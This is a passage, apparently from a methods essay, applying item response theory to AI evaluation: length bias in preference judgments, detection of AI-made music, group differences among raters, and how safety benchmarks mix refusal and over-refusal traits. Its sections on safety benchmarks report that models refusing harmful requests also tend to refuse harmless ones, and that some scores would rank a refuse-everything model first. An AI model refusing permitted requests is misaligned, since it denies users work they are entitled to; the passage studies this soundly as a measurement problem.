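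A simple model splits the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that doesn't:

win rate before = 0.5 + Q + L, win rate after = 0.5 + Q − L.

This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the advantage is associated with length. The model predicts that the excellent document would win 57.0% of the time if both documents were the same length. Detecting a win rate of 70.3% takes about 64 votes by Lee's formula, and detecting one of 57.0% takes about 540.

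The split doesn't show that the lawyers were biased towards length, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions, and writing to a word count may have changed the quality of the new versions. The 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the lawyers probably recognised something besides length, though perhaps very little.

The results by experience also raise doubts about the key. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice favoured the higher level 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with twenty years or more. If the instructions had produced what experts regard as better work, the more experienced lawyers would probably have favoured the higher level more often. The most senior lawyers may have cared less about the kind of thoroughness that the instructions rewarded.

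### Songs with a true answer

Judgments about who made a song can be checked against a known answer, unlike judgments of a legal memo. *Echoes of Humanity* paired songs made with Suno, an AI music service, with songs by independent musicians from a collection that predates such services. Each of 308 listeners heard four scored pairs, two matched at random and two from a set of ten that the researchers had selected for similar sound. Listeners could name either song as AI-made, say that both or neither were, or say that they couldn't tell.

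Listeners who chose one song from a pair were right 53% of the time on random pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and 66% of the time on similar pairs. The correct answer was equally certain in both cases. Similar songs may be easier to judge because they differ in fewer irrelevant ways, such as genre, so signs of machine production stand out.

The researchers fitted the two-parameter curve and found a mean discrimination of 0.016 for random pairs and 0.024 for similar ones. Under a common guideline, anything below 0.35 is very low. On the usual scale of ability, a discrimination of 0.016 means that a listener two standard deviations above average is less than two percentage points more likely to be right than a listener two standard deviations below. The difficulty parameter also becomes meaningless. Only 34% of all answers were correct, and a curve this flat passes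 through 34% at average ability only if the difficulty is about 41 standard deviations above the average listener's ability.

The model explained almost nothing about who got which pair right (its pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was about 0.003), so the researchers replaced it with a mixed-effects regression, which they considered less dependent on assumptions that the data didn't support. The regression predicts each answer from the type of pair, the time spent listening and the listener's background, and adjusts for individual pairs and listeners. Its pseudo-R² was 0.44, but the two figures aren't comparable because the regression also uses the option the listener picked, and "both", "neither" and "can't tell" were always wrong.

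The tiny discriminations may be due more to how the model was fitted than to the songs. Four answers reveal very little about a listener's ability. Each similar pair had about 62 responses, so even if every ability were known exactly, the standard error of its discrimination would be about 0.27 on the usual scale. Yet the reported effect size implies that the estimates within each group typically differed by only about 0.003. Something in the fit, such as a strong prior or an unusual scale, probably kept them this close.

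In the regression, listeners who knew AI music services or had played an instrument for more than ten years also did better. The ability to spot AI music therefore varies between people, and a near-zero discrimination doesn't prove that no pair can measure that variation. The 53% success rate is better evidence that having a true answer isn't enough to make a pair informative, because a pair on which most people are guessing can't reveal much about who listens well.

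The scoring also made ability harder to measure. Listeners who said they couldn't tell got no credit, while those who guessed between the two songs were right about half the time. A fitted ability would reflect willingness to guess as well as listening skill.

### Differential item functioning

A pair can also have a flat curve because two groups of judges respond to it differently. An item shows differential item functioning when test-takers from two groups have the same ability θ but different chances of giving the keyed answer. The item may be harder for one group, which shifts that group's curve sideways, or it may discriminate more sharply in one group, which makes that group's curve steeper.

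Two groups of models can differ in average score even when every item behaves the same way for both. Closed and open models had very different means on HarmBench, but when Stewart and colleagues compared only models of similar ability, no item behaved differently for the two groups.

Stewart and colleagues used the Mantel–Haenszel method, which sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability, compares the two groups' odds of passing an item within each band, and then combines the results across bands. To decide how large a difference should count, they simulated 5,000 response matrices with no group differences.

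Comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in this way flagged 13 of 398 items. Matching the models on separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text left only one flag. Whether an item functions differently thus depends on which ability the models are matched on. The groups are also small, and models from the same developer aren't independent test-takers.

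Items can also function differently across languages when their answers are checkable. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' responses to the same questions in English and other languages. An average of 48% of the tested items functioned differently from the English version on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 32% did on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A sum has the same answer in Swahili as in English, so a difference in difficulty points to the translation or to the models' command of the language.

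### What it would mean for a value-laden pair

Suppose a prompt asks how a family should share the care of an elderly parent. One answer puts duty first, the other puts personal freedom first, and the answer key favours duty. Two groups of judges are the same size and have the same range of abilities, as measured on other pairs. The first group values duty more, the second values freedom more, and judges with higher ability apply their group's values more consistently. Among judges with ability θ = 1, those in the first group match the key 94% of the time and those in the second match it 6% of the time.

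When the groups are pooled, judges match the key 50% of the time at every level of ability, so the pair has a discrimination of zero. It looks the same as a pair on which every judge tosses a coin, even though able judges' verdicts are highly predictable once their group is known. The result also depends on the mix of groups in the sample. If the first group makes up 80% of the judges, the share matching the key rises from 54% at θ = −1 to 76% at θ = 1, and the pair seems to discriminate fairly well. If it makes up 20%, the share falls as ability rises, and an audit like Land and Bikel's could flag the key as wrong.

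An analysis of differential item functioning can distinguish a pair on which groups of raters prefer different answers from one on which raters choose at random, but it doesn't show what to do with the pair. A difference between groups is a defect to repair on a mathematics pair, but on a value-laden pair it may accurately reflect a disagreement, and deleting the pair would remove that disagreement from the test. Statistical models for raters who disagree offer a way to keep it.

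The method can also miss a bias that runs through the whole test, because such a bias looks like a difference in ability. If the answer key for every pair reflects the first group's values, judges in the second group do badly throughout and get a low θ. Matching on θ then compares able members of the second group with weak members of the first, and no single pair needs to stand out.

Group differences of this sort occur in real annotation. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that people were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial identity. Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate such comments and found that the models' sensitivity to the targeted group differed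 systematically from human raters'.

HUMAINE's age differences might have a similar cause, but the study can't show this because it didn't measure how well the participants judge. A proper test would give every age group the same conversations to judge, along with some pairs whose correct answers are undisputed, and then compare participants of different ages who scored equally well on those pairs.

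## Safety questions that measure more than one trait

The pair about caring for an elderly parent had a flat curve because two groups of judges preferred different answers. A question's curve can also look flat if the question measures a different trait from most of the test, even when everyone accepts its answer key. This happens in safety benchmarks because some questions reward a model for refusing and others for answering.

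The items here are single prompts, not preference pairs. A model writes a reply, and a program or another language model marks it as wanted or unwanted. The curves and information formulas use only those marks, so they work the same way as for pairs.

### Eight benchmarks and three traits

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected replies from 192 language models to prompts from eight safety benchmarks. After they dropped prompts that no model answered or that every model answered alike, 5,067 remained. Five of the benchmarks consist of harmful requests and give credit for refusing. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful and gives credit for answering.

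The researchers fitted the two-parameter curve to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight abilities. For the 134 models with complete results, they then used factor analysis to find a few underlying traits that could reproduce the correlations between the eight abilities. One trait explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

| Trait | Benchmarks | What marked the replies |
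|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A similarity measure; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for matching text |

Strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, while strictness and contextual harm have a correlation of 0.65.

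The last column is a reason for caution about the trait names, because benchmarks that share a trait also tend to share a way of marking replies. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so "contextual harm" may partly reflect text matching. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models across dozens of benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted the similarity of two rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

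The number of traits is also uncertain. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all the prompts at once, a second trait greatly improved predictions for unseen models, a third improved them about half as much, and a fourth added little. One of their criteria supported only two traits, and they conclude that there are at least two.

### Why strict models lose points on harmless prompts

Ability on HarmBench correlated with ability on SORRY-Bench at 0.89, but both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

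A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose models differ in judgement s, which is how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and in caution t, which is how readily they refuse anything that looks alarming. A benchmark of harmful requests then measures s + t, because both qualities lead to refusals. A benchmark of harmless requests measures s − t, because caution now costs points. If s and t are unrelated, the correlation between the two benchmarks is

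(Var(s) − Var(t)) / (Var(s) + Var(t)).

A correlation between −0.67 and −0.77 means that caution varies five to eight times as much as judgement. On this reading, the models differ much more in how readily they refuse requests than in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If they differed mostly in judgement, the correlation would be positive.

If a single safety score is the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and all three have the same spread, OR-Bench-Hard has a correlation of −0.32 with that score, even though it makes up a third of it. A model that answers more harmless requests will therefore typically have a lower safety score.

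The same thing happens to individual prompts. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one trait to the whole suite, the average loading (a measure of how strongly a prompt depends on the trait) was 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. A typical OR-Bench-Hard prompt therefore has a falling curve. Land and Bikel took such a curve as a sign of a wrong key, but here the key may be correct. Software that allows only positive discriminations fits such a prompt with a nearly flat curve. Either way, someone who selects prompts by discrimination will discard it.

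One remedy is to reverse the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that this raised the correlation between the ranking from 25 adaptively chosen prompts and the ranking on the three-benchmark average from 0.79 to 0.96. They argue that a score should combine benchmarks that point in the same direction. But the reversed score gives credit for needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would rank first. This score is easy to estimate because models differ so much in caution.

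Adding s + t and s − t, by contrast, cancels the caution and leaves judgement, which is arguably closer to what a developer wants but harder to estimate because models differ less in it. Anyone who averages the two kinds of benchmark is also making a value judgement, because the weights they choose determine how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

### Sharp on its own trait, flat on the average

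A multidimensional item response model gives each model several abilities and each item a discrimination for each of them. With two traits, the curve becomes

P(right) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d),

where d sets how easy the item is overall (it isn't the ceiling d of the four-parameter curve). If an analyst then describes the item with one trait only, differences in the other trait blur the curve. Chalmers, Falk and Reise (2026), in *A General Approach for Estimating Projective IRT Models*, give an example with discriminations of 3.06 and 2.96 on two traits. Averaged over the second trait, the item has a discrimination of only 1.53 on the first.

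The loss can be much greater when the item depends only on the trait that the analyst ignores. Let θ₁ be the tendency to refuse harmful requests and θ₂ the tendency to answer harmless ones, with a correlation of −0.7. A harmless prompt with a₁ = 0, a₂ = 2 and d = 0 separates models well on θ₂. A model one standard deviation below average on θ₂ answers it 12% of the time, compared with 88% for a model one standard deviation above average.

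Now suppose the analyst has only each model's average score, which weights each of the two traits by its share of the prompts. The table shows how often models with low and high average scores answer the same harmless prompt.

| Share of harmless prompts in the test | One standard deviation below the mean score | One standard deviation above | Apparent discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 28% | −0.94 |
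| 40% | 52% | 48% | −0.06 |
| 70% | 16% | 84% | 1.66 |

The prompt and the models are the same in every row, but the prompt looks worthless in a test with 40% harmless prompts and looks as if its answer key were wrong in a test with 10%.

It would also be hard to notice that the harmless prompts were missing. In the test with 10% harmless prompts, θ₁ alone has a correlation above 0.99 with the average score, so a shorter test could drop all of them and still reproduce the original ranking almost perfectly. A model that refuses everything would then get full marks.

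Preference pairs can have the same problem. In some of RM-Bench's safety pairs, the response labelled as better is a refusal, while in others, such as Land and Bikel's example of a user who wants to beat his wife at checkers, it is meant to be the helpful answer. A reward model that favours refusals would agree with the labels on the first kind of pair but not on the second.

The same arithmetic applies to these pairs, but the correlation of −0.7 may not hold. Choosing between two answers is a different task from writing one, and a reward model may recognise that a refusal is needless even when a chatbot would have refused. Fitting the two kinds of safety pair separately would show whether mixing them contributes to the low discrimination of safety pairs in the audit.

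### Several traits within one benchmark

Even a benchmark that only rewards refusing can measure more than one trait. Stewart and colleagues fitted HarmBench with one trait and with three, one each for its direct, embedded and copyright requests. On held-out responses from 81 models, the typical probability that the fit gave to what a model did rose from 72% with the best one-trait curve to 77% with three traits.

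The traits for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the trait for copyright. Stewart and colleagues think that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model can't reproduce song lyrics it never memorised, however willing it is. But copyright doesn't account for the whole result. After the researchers removed the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted better than one, though by a smaller margin.

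Desai and colleagues also found that, of all the pairs of concepts they compared, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones benefited most from being modeled as separate abilities. They fitted pairs of benchmarks first with one shared ability and then with a separate ability for each benchmark, and measured how often each fit ranked a right response above a wrong one. Separate abilities raised that figure by 6.2 percentage points when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal, compared with 2.1 points for two refusal benchmarks and 1.0 for two over-refusal benchmarks. This supports reporting the two scores separately, but it doesn't show whether they measure two traits or opposite ends of one. The shared-ability model can't represent an inverse relationship, so separate abilities would improve the fit in either case.

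A different mix of benchmarks can produce different traits. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety, without labelling the benchmarks by type. Two main traits emerged, safety and general reasoning. XSTest, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts, was split between them. In WildJailbreak, the 250 harmless prompts were tied more to reasoning and the other 2,000 more to safety. With reasoning benchmarks included, answering a harmless request seemed to depend partly on understanding it, which fits the role of judgement in the simple model above.

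### A short test for each trait

If a suite measures three traits, one remedy is to build a separate test for each. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 prompts each, which together use under 2% of the suite. They chose the prompts using three quarters of the models and checked the results on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. For comparison, they drew random sets of the same size with the same number of prompts from each benchmark.

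| Trait | Error, chosen prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The rank correlations measure how closely the order of the models on the short test matches their order on the full set. Choosing prompts instead of sampling them at random improved the match most for truthfulness and made almost no difference for contextual harm. For strictness, even 25 random prompts gave nearly the same order as the full set, which shows how repetitive those benchmarks are.

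A plain-language summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives each test's error as about 5% of a standard deviation. This is hard to reconcile with the rank correlations, which suggest errors of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. The errors in the table make more sense as differences of about 4 to 7 percentage points in the full score.

Separate tests preserve accuracy on the less common traits. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same number of prompts in a single test of the whole suite, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. A single test divides its prompts between traits, and most of this suite concerns refusals. Quotas for each domain can also keep a less common trait in a shorter test.

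### A few sharp questions among many weak ones

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, measured how much discrimination varies between prompts within each of six safety benchmarks. They fitted one trait to each benchmark and computed the coefficient of variation of the discriminations (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which would be zero if every prompt discriminated equally well.

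They also ran adaptive tests, which give each model the most informative prompt for its current estimated ability, then update the estimate and repeat. The table shows how many prompts such a test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and the correlation reached with the same number of random prompts.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Coefficient of variation | Prompts needed by adaptive test | Rank correlation, random prompts |
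|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 0.93 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.75 |

A prompt's peak information grows with the square of its discrimination, so information varies more across prompts than discrimination does. If discriminations follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for positive quantities with a long upper tail, the most discriminating tenth of the prompts holds about 64% of the total peak information when the coefficient of variation is 0.97, and about 34% when it is 0.46. This concentration is why selecting prompts can greatly reduce the number needed. On AIR-Bench, the advantage of selection disappeared at around 50 prompts because few prompts were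 highly discriminating.

The same concentration makes a short test narrow. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and a test of six prompts can include at most six of them. It may rank models correctly overall and still miss that a model is unsafe in one of the other 308. Spagliardi and colleagues measured success by agreement with the benchmark's average, which can't show whether a short test misses such problems. They acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait and that a model could resist direct requests but fail in other ways.

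Selecting prompts doesn't always help, even when their discrimination is uneven. On HarmBench, random prompts did as well as chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random prompts did better in large tests: about 556 of them reached 0.90, while the adaptive test reached only 0.82 with 3,000. A fixed set of 3,000 prompts chosen for information also reached 0.82, but this rose to 0.91 when the set had to cover four levels of difficulty. Selecting only for information had evidently left out prompts that mattered for the full ranking.

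Some prompts may also rank among the sharpest by chance. SafetyBench had only 29 models, ten of which the researchers held back for testing. Jiang and colleagues found that estimates for single items can be unreliable in samples this small. To measure the problem, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each prompt's discrimination on half of their models, picked the 25 sharpest prompts, and re-estimated their discrimination on the other half. The prompts kept only 28% of their original discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards the middle raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

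A prompt can also reliably separate models by a trait other than safety. WMDP, which has the most uneven discriminations of the six benchmarks, tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. It counts a model as safe when the model fails to give the correct answer. Ai2 found that scores on the full WMDP, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning and had no significant correlation with safety. A short test made from the most discriminating biology questions would probably rank models mainly by their lack of biology knowledge.

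## Why checkable pairs separate models better

In Land and Bikel's audit, checkable subsets had a mean discrimination of 11.1, against 7.1 for the others. At least five mechanisms could produce such a gap. The keys may have fewer errors in checkable domains, or the ability scale may be weighted towards mathematics. Models may agree too often on the other pairs, the people whose judgments set the keys may have different preferences, or developers may build checkable pairs with clearer flaws. Only some of these mechanisms would persist in a perfect test.

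### Errors in the keys

Let P be the chance that a model picks the better answer in a pair. If the key is wrong, the model matches it only by picking the worse answer, which happens with probability 1 − P. If a share ε of a subset's keys is wrong, the average chance of a match is

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

The floor stays at one half, the ceiling falls to 1 − ε, and the slope is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.15, the slope falls by 30%. The information at θ = b falls by 58%, because it depends on the square of the slope and the responses also become more variable. With four answers, the slope falls by only 20% if the wrong answers are equally popular.

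The audit's flags give a rough idea of how much the keys differ in accuracy. Land and Bikel flagged 4.5% of the checkable preference items they fitted and 9.2% of the others. If every flag were a wrong key, the formula would make the checkable slopes about 11% steeper, but they are 56% steeper. Clean keys and steep slopes also don't go together across subsets. The precise-instruction items in RewardBench 2 have a mean discrimination of 9.8, although the audit flagged 21% of them. The items in the factual tests have a mean of 7.2, and the audit flagged only 0.5% of them. In the music study, the key was certainly right, and many listeners still guessed.

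A fitted discrimination can fall much further than the average slope, though, because Land and Bikel fixed the ceiling at 1 at this stage. On a curve with a = 11.1, b = 0 and that ceiling, a model at θ = 1 misses a pair about once in 130,000 tries, so a few misses by strong models make the fitted curve much flatter. For pairs of average difficulty and normally distributed abilities, 15% wrong keys would lower the fitted a from 11.1 to about 1.4, and roughly 0.5% would lower it to 7.1. Careless slips by strong models would also lower it.

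Land and Bikel filtered items on r before estimating the slopes, which weakens this explanation. The filter removed 97% of the flagged items, so they made up less than 0.2% of the items that remained. Wrong keys that both the filter and the flags missed could still have an effect.

The calculation also casts some doubt on the published values. Strong models probably make more than one mistake in 200 responses, so a true slope of 11 per standard deviation is hard to believe. The fitted abilities may have had a standard deviation below the 1 that Land and Bikel aimed for. If so, the true slopes per standard deviation are lower than the published ones, but the ratio between any two subsets' slopes is unchanged.

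### A scale set by mathematics and code

A pair can be sharp and still look flat if θ measures a different skill. Suppose a pair depends on a skill t, with the curve σ(at), and that t and θ both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Then

t = ρθ + √(1 − ρ²)e,

where e is normally distributed variation that has nothing to do with θ. Models with the same θ have different values of e, so the curve against θ is the average of σ(aρθ + a√(1 − ρ²)e) over e.

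A logistic curve is very close to a cumulative normal curve stretched by a factor of 1.7. Averaging a cumulative normal curve over normal variation gives another one, only wider. Its squared width grows from 1.7² to 1.7² + a²(1 − ρ²), so the slope aρ shrinks by the ratio of the two widths:

a′ = aρ / √(1 + a²(1 − ρ²)/2.89).

The 2.89 is 1.7². A guessing floor doesn't change the result, because the averaging affects only the σ part of the curve. In a worked example by Chalmers and colleagues, the approximation is never off by more than about 0.011 in probability.

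| Correlation ρ between the skill and θ | Apparent discrimination if a = 2 | Apparent discrimination if a = 11.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.91 | 6.63 |
| 0.90 | 1.60 | 3.31 |
| 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations of 0.65 and 0.01 between refusal strictness and their other two safety traits. Even prompts that separate models very well on truthfulness would look worthless on a scale of strictness.

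Sharp pairs lose the most discrimination, because as a grows, a′ approaches a limit of 1.7ρ/√(1 − ρ²), which depends only on the correlation ρ. A subset's fitted discrimination therefore sets a minimum on the correlation between θ and the skill the subset depends on. For a fitted discrimination of 7.1, the minimum is 0.97. For the factuality subset of RewardBench 2, whose fitted discrimination is 3.6, it is 0.90. If the fitted abilities spread only a third as widely as intended, these minimums fall to 0.81 and 0.58.

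High correlations in a broad panel can hide differences that matter among similar models. Suppose the correlation is 0.98 across all 114 models. In a group where θ has a quarter of that spread, the same variation in e lowers the correlation to 0.78. Someone choosing between frontier models would therefore see much larger differences between the skills than the audit suggests.

Some results don't fit this explanation. Discrimination was higher for RM-Bench's chat pairs with matching styles than for its code pairs, and higher for RewardBench 2's focus items than for its mathematics items. The advantage of objective tests in the WorldPM experiments doesn't depend on θ.

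The scale can't be corrected by looking at θ alone. Sabel, Holling and Doebler (2026) point out in *Projection of multidimensional count data IRT models and their empirical indistinguishability* that fitting a one-trait model to data that depend on several traits gives an ability that mixes them in unknown proportions. They instead build on a method Ip proposed in 2010, fitting all the traits and then averaging over every trait except the one of interest. In their simulations of tests scored by counts, this ordered the test-takers more accurately than a one-trait fit, but it didn't reduce bias and was no better than keeping all the traits.

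### Pairs on which every model agrees

A pair gives almost no information about the models in a panel when its curve is flat across their abilities, even if it is steep elsewhere. With a floor of one half, a pair with a = 2 and b = 0 gives 0.333 units of information about a model at θ = 0. A pair with the same a but b = −3 gives 0.005, about a seventieth as much, because nearly every model in the panel gets it right.

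When all the models give the same answer, the data can't show how steep the pair's curve is, so researchers usually drop the pair. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues justify this by saying that a prompt with no variation in answers contains no information about differences within their group of models. This applies only to that group, since adding a single model that had lost its safety training could make some of those prompts informative.

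A pair that tests whether a model will explain how to poison someone may be important even when every model agrees on it, because it could reveal a later model that fails. Information measures only how well a pair ranks the models being compared, so the information from such a pair is zero.

Unanimous items can't explain the gap between 11.1 and 7.1, because Land and Bikel removed them before estimating the slopes. But their filters removed a larger share of the uncheckable items, so if the remaining items were equally informative, an uncheckable item from the original benchmarks would give 11% less information on average than a checkable one.

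Checkable domains run out of informative questions too. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of saturation. A test reaches its ceiling when the best two or three models score around 95%, but it can still separate the rest. It stops discriminating when most models score above 90%. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored between 87.6% and 91.5%. When they had to write simple logical proofs that a program could check, they scored 35%, 94% and 49% respectively.

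Both tests are checkable, so the difference must come from the tasks. But the example also shows that when models catch up in a checkable domain, a developer can write a harder problem and still know which answer is right. It is less clear how to make a condolence note harder to write, and people may not agree on which of two excellent notes is better.

### Raters with different standards

Suppose a share w of the raters behind a set of keys prefers one kind of answer, and the rest prefer the opposite. A model that follows the majority's standard with probability P matches the keys with probability

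wP + (1 − w)(1 − P) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)P.

This is the formula for wrong keys with ε = 1 − w. An 80% majority reduces the slope to 60% of its original value, and an even split reduces it to zero. An analyst can't tell from the response matrix alone whether a fifth of the keys are wrong or a fifth of the raters have different preferences.

Most groups disagree on only some questions. If they disagree on a share m of the pairs, the factor becomes 1 − 2m(1 − w). For example, if a third of the raters belong to the minority and the groups disagree on 30% of the pairs, the slope falls by 20%. It falls far more on the disputed pairs alone, but averaging them with the undisputed pairs hides this.

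*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures how often this happens by computing the probability that two groups of voters prefer different chatbots in the same pair. It reports substantial differences between groups on LMArena. Chance can also reverse a close contest when there are few votes. In the paper's HUMAINE sample, which covers 15 chatbots, the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair. If that group really preferred one chatbot 56% of the time, the other would still win most of the 13 votes about a third of the time.

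Demographic differences explain only about 1% of individual judgements in HUMAINE, which suggests that age, ethnicity and politics don't flatten the curves much in ordinary conversation. Standards could still differ strongly within each group, or on topics that participants rarely raised. The audit provides little evidence about this mechanism, because most of its uncheckable pairs contain a recognisable flaw and don't depend on taste.

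### One flaw or many small differences

Two solutions to an equation can be identical except for one wrong sign, whereas two condolence notes by different writers will differ in length, warmth, formality, rhythm and many other ways. Each of these differences may make some models more likely to choose a note and others less likely.

This flattens the curve in much the same way as a mismatch between skills. Suppose a model's log-odds of preferring the keyed answer are a(θ − b) plus a contribution from each of n incidental differences. If the contributions are independent of one another and of θ, and each varies between models with a standard deviation of τ, averaging over them gives

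a′ = a / √(1 + nτ²/2.89).

Many small incidental differences can together lower the discrimination substantially. With a = 2 and τ = 0.5, one difference lowers it to 1.92, and twenty lower it to 1.21.

The result changes if the models share a bias toward long answers. If the bias is equally strong in all of them, length changes a pair's difficulty but not its slope. If it is stronger in weak models, a pair with a short correct answer has a steeper curve, as may have happened with RM-Bench's hard code and mathematics pairs.

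The music study is the most direct evidence for this mechanism, since the answer key was equally certain for every pair of songs. Listeners who chose one song were right more often when the two songs were similar, and the advantage was larger for songs with lyrics. For those songs, *Echoes of Humanity* reports 75% accuracy on similar pairs and 53% on random ones. Fewer than 2.5% of possible pairs within a genre passed the researchers' threshold for similarity, and the final test used only ten.

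Legal writing offers more support, because the lawyers' pooled comparisons usually recovered the intended order even though the documents had no checkable answer. Yang and colleagues built in the differences in quality to avoid defining quality by the methods they wanted to compare. But most of the better documents' advantage was associated with length, so a developer who makes a pair sharp by building in a large difference may still measure something unintended.

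Poor construction may also explain why HUMAINE has so many ties on trust and ethics. Petrova and colleagues suspect that open conversations don't consistently bring out these qualities.

### Facts about the domain and products of the test

If a pair has a right key, a wrong key is an error in the test, and correcting it restores the slope. A domain may really require a separate skill, but the curve for its pairs is flat because they are placed on a scale that measures something else. Agreement between models depends on which models take the test and can disappear when new ones are added.

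Raters' different standards are part of the domain, so more careful annotation would record their disagreement more accurately but would not remove it. A separate answer key for each group of raters could give each group a steep curve, but the test would then no longer produce a single ranking of models.

Construction is harder to classify. A developer can usually remove some incidental differences between subjective answers. Adding a decisive flaw is also easy, but it may change what the pair measures. If one condolence note gets the dead person's name wrong, almost everyone will prefer the other. The pair will then separate careful models from careless ones, but it will test attention to facts rather than tone.

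The curves for subjective pairs might remain flat even after all these problems are removed. People with the same standards may have only weak preferences between two good notes. A flat curve would then be accurate, because there would be little difference in quality to detect.

The factual tests are hard to reconcile with several of the explanations. They have clean answer keys, mostly mathematical questions, and wrong options with definite errors, yet their slopes are no steeper than those of the uncheckable pairs.

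The gap between 11.1 and 7.1 is therefore weak evidence about subjective domains. Even if the abilities spread only a third as widely as intended, a few percent of wrong keys or a correlation of about 0.89 between two skills could produce the whole gap.

### A refit that could tell them apart

Researchers could test several of these explanations with Land and Bikel's released responses, without running the models again. The main change would be to estimate ability twice, once from checkable pairs only (θ_C) and once from subjective pairs only (θ_S), and then measure both kinds of pair on both scales. If the original scale caused the gap, subjective pairs should become steep on θ_S and checkable pairs should become flatter. If subjective pairs stay flat even on θ_S, something else must have caused the gap.

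Researchers shouldn't estimate a pair's slope on an ability scale that the same pair helped set, because the pair's own results would inflate the slope. They could divide each domain's pairs in half, use one half to estimate ability and the other to estimate discrimination, and then swap the halves. They would also need to estimate θ_S and θ_C with equal precision. A standard error of 0.2 makes the correlation between estimated and true ability about 0.98, which alone would lower a discrimination of 11.1 to 6.6. Using the same number of pairs in each domain wouldn't be enough, since subjective pairs may each give less information.

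A joint fit with two correlated abilities would avoid some of this trouble by estimating the error along with the slopes. Chalmers and colleagues recommend comparing a one-trait fit with a several-trait fit averaged down to one trait, to see how much an analyst loses by ignoring the other traits. But pairs that share an ignored skill remain correlated after the averaging, and Sabel and colleagues warn that standard methods then make the ability estimates look too precise.

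People would have to recheck the keys before the refit, without seeing the models' answers. They should record how many raters prefer each answer and which group each rater belongs to, so that a disputed key isn't taken for a wrong one. When Stanford AIMS Lab planted eight defective questions in a simulated test, all eight had the lowest correlations with the rest. But the lab cautions that a low correlation can also mark a different skill. Dropping pairs with a low r, as the audit did, would therefore risk losing pairs that this experiment needs.

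Researchers should also match the two domains by difficulty. The share of models that choose the better answer is a convenient measure of difficulty because it doesn't depend on either domain's scale. Researchers should let the ceiling vary in the fit, so that a few mistakes by strong models can't flatten the curves for a whole subset, and they should report how widely the models' abilities spread.

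| Explanation | Change to the test | Expected result for subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the keys | Correct the keys | Slope rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) |
| Scale set by other skills | Estimate ability from other subjective pairs | Slope rises, while checkable pairs get flatter |
| Agreement | Match the share of models that choose the better answer | Information becomes comparable, but a needn't change |
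| Different standards | Use one group's keys at a time | Slope rises by a factor of 1/(2w − 1) if the groups always disagree |
| Many incidental differences | Change one feature and hold the rest fixed | Slope rises towards its value without incidental differences |

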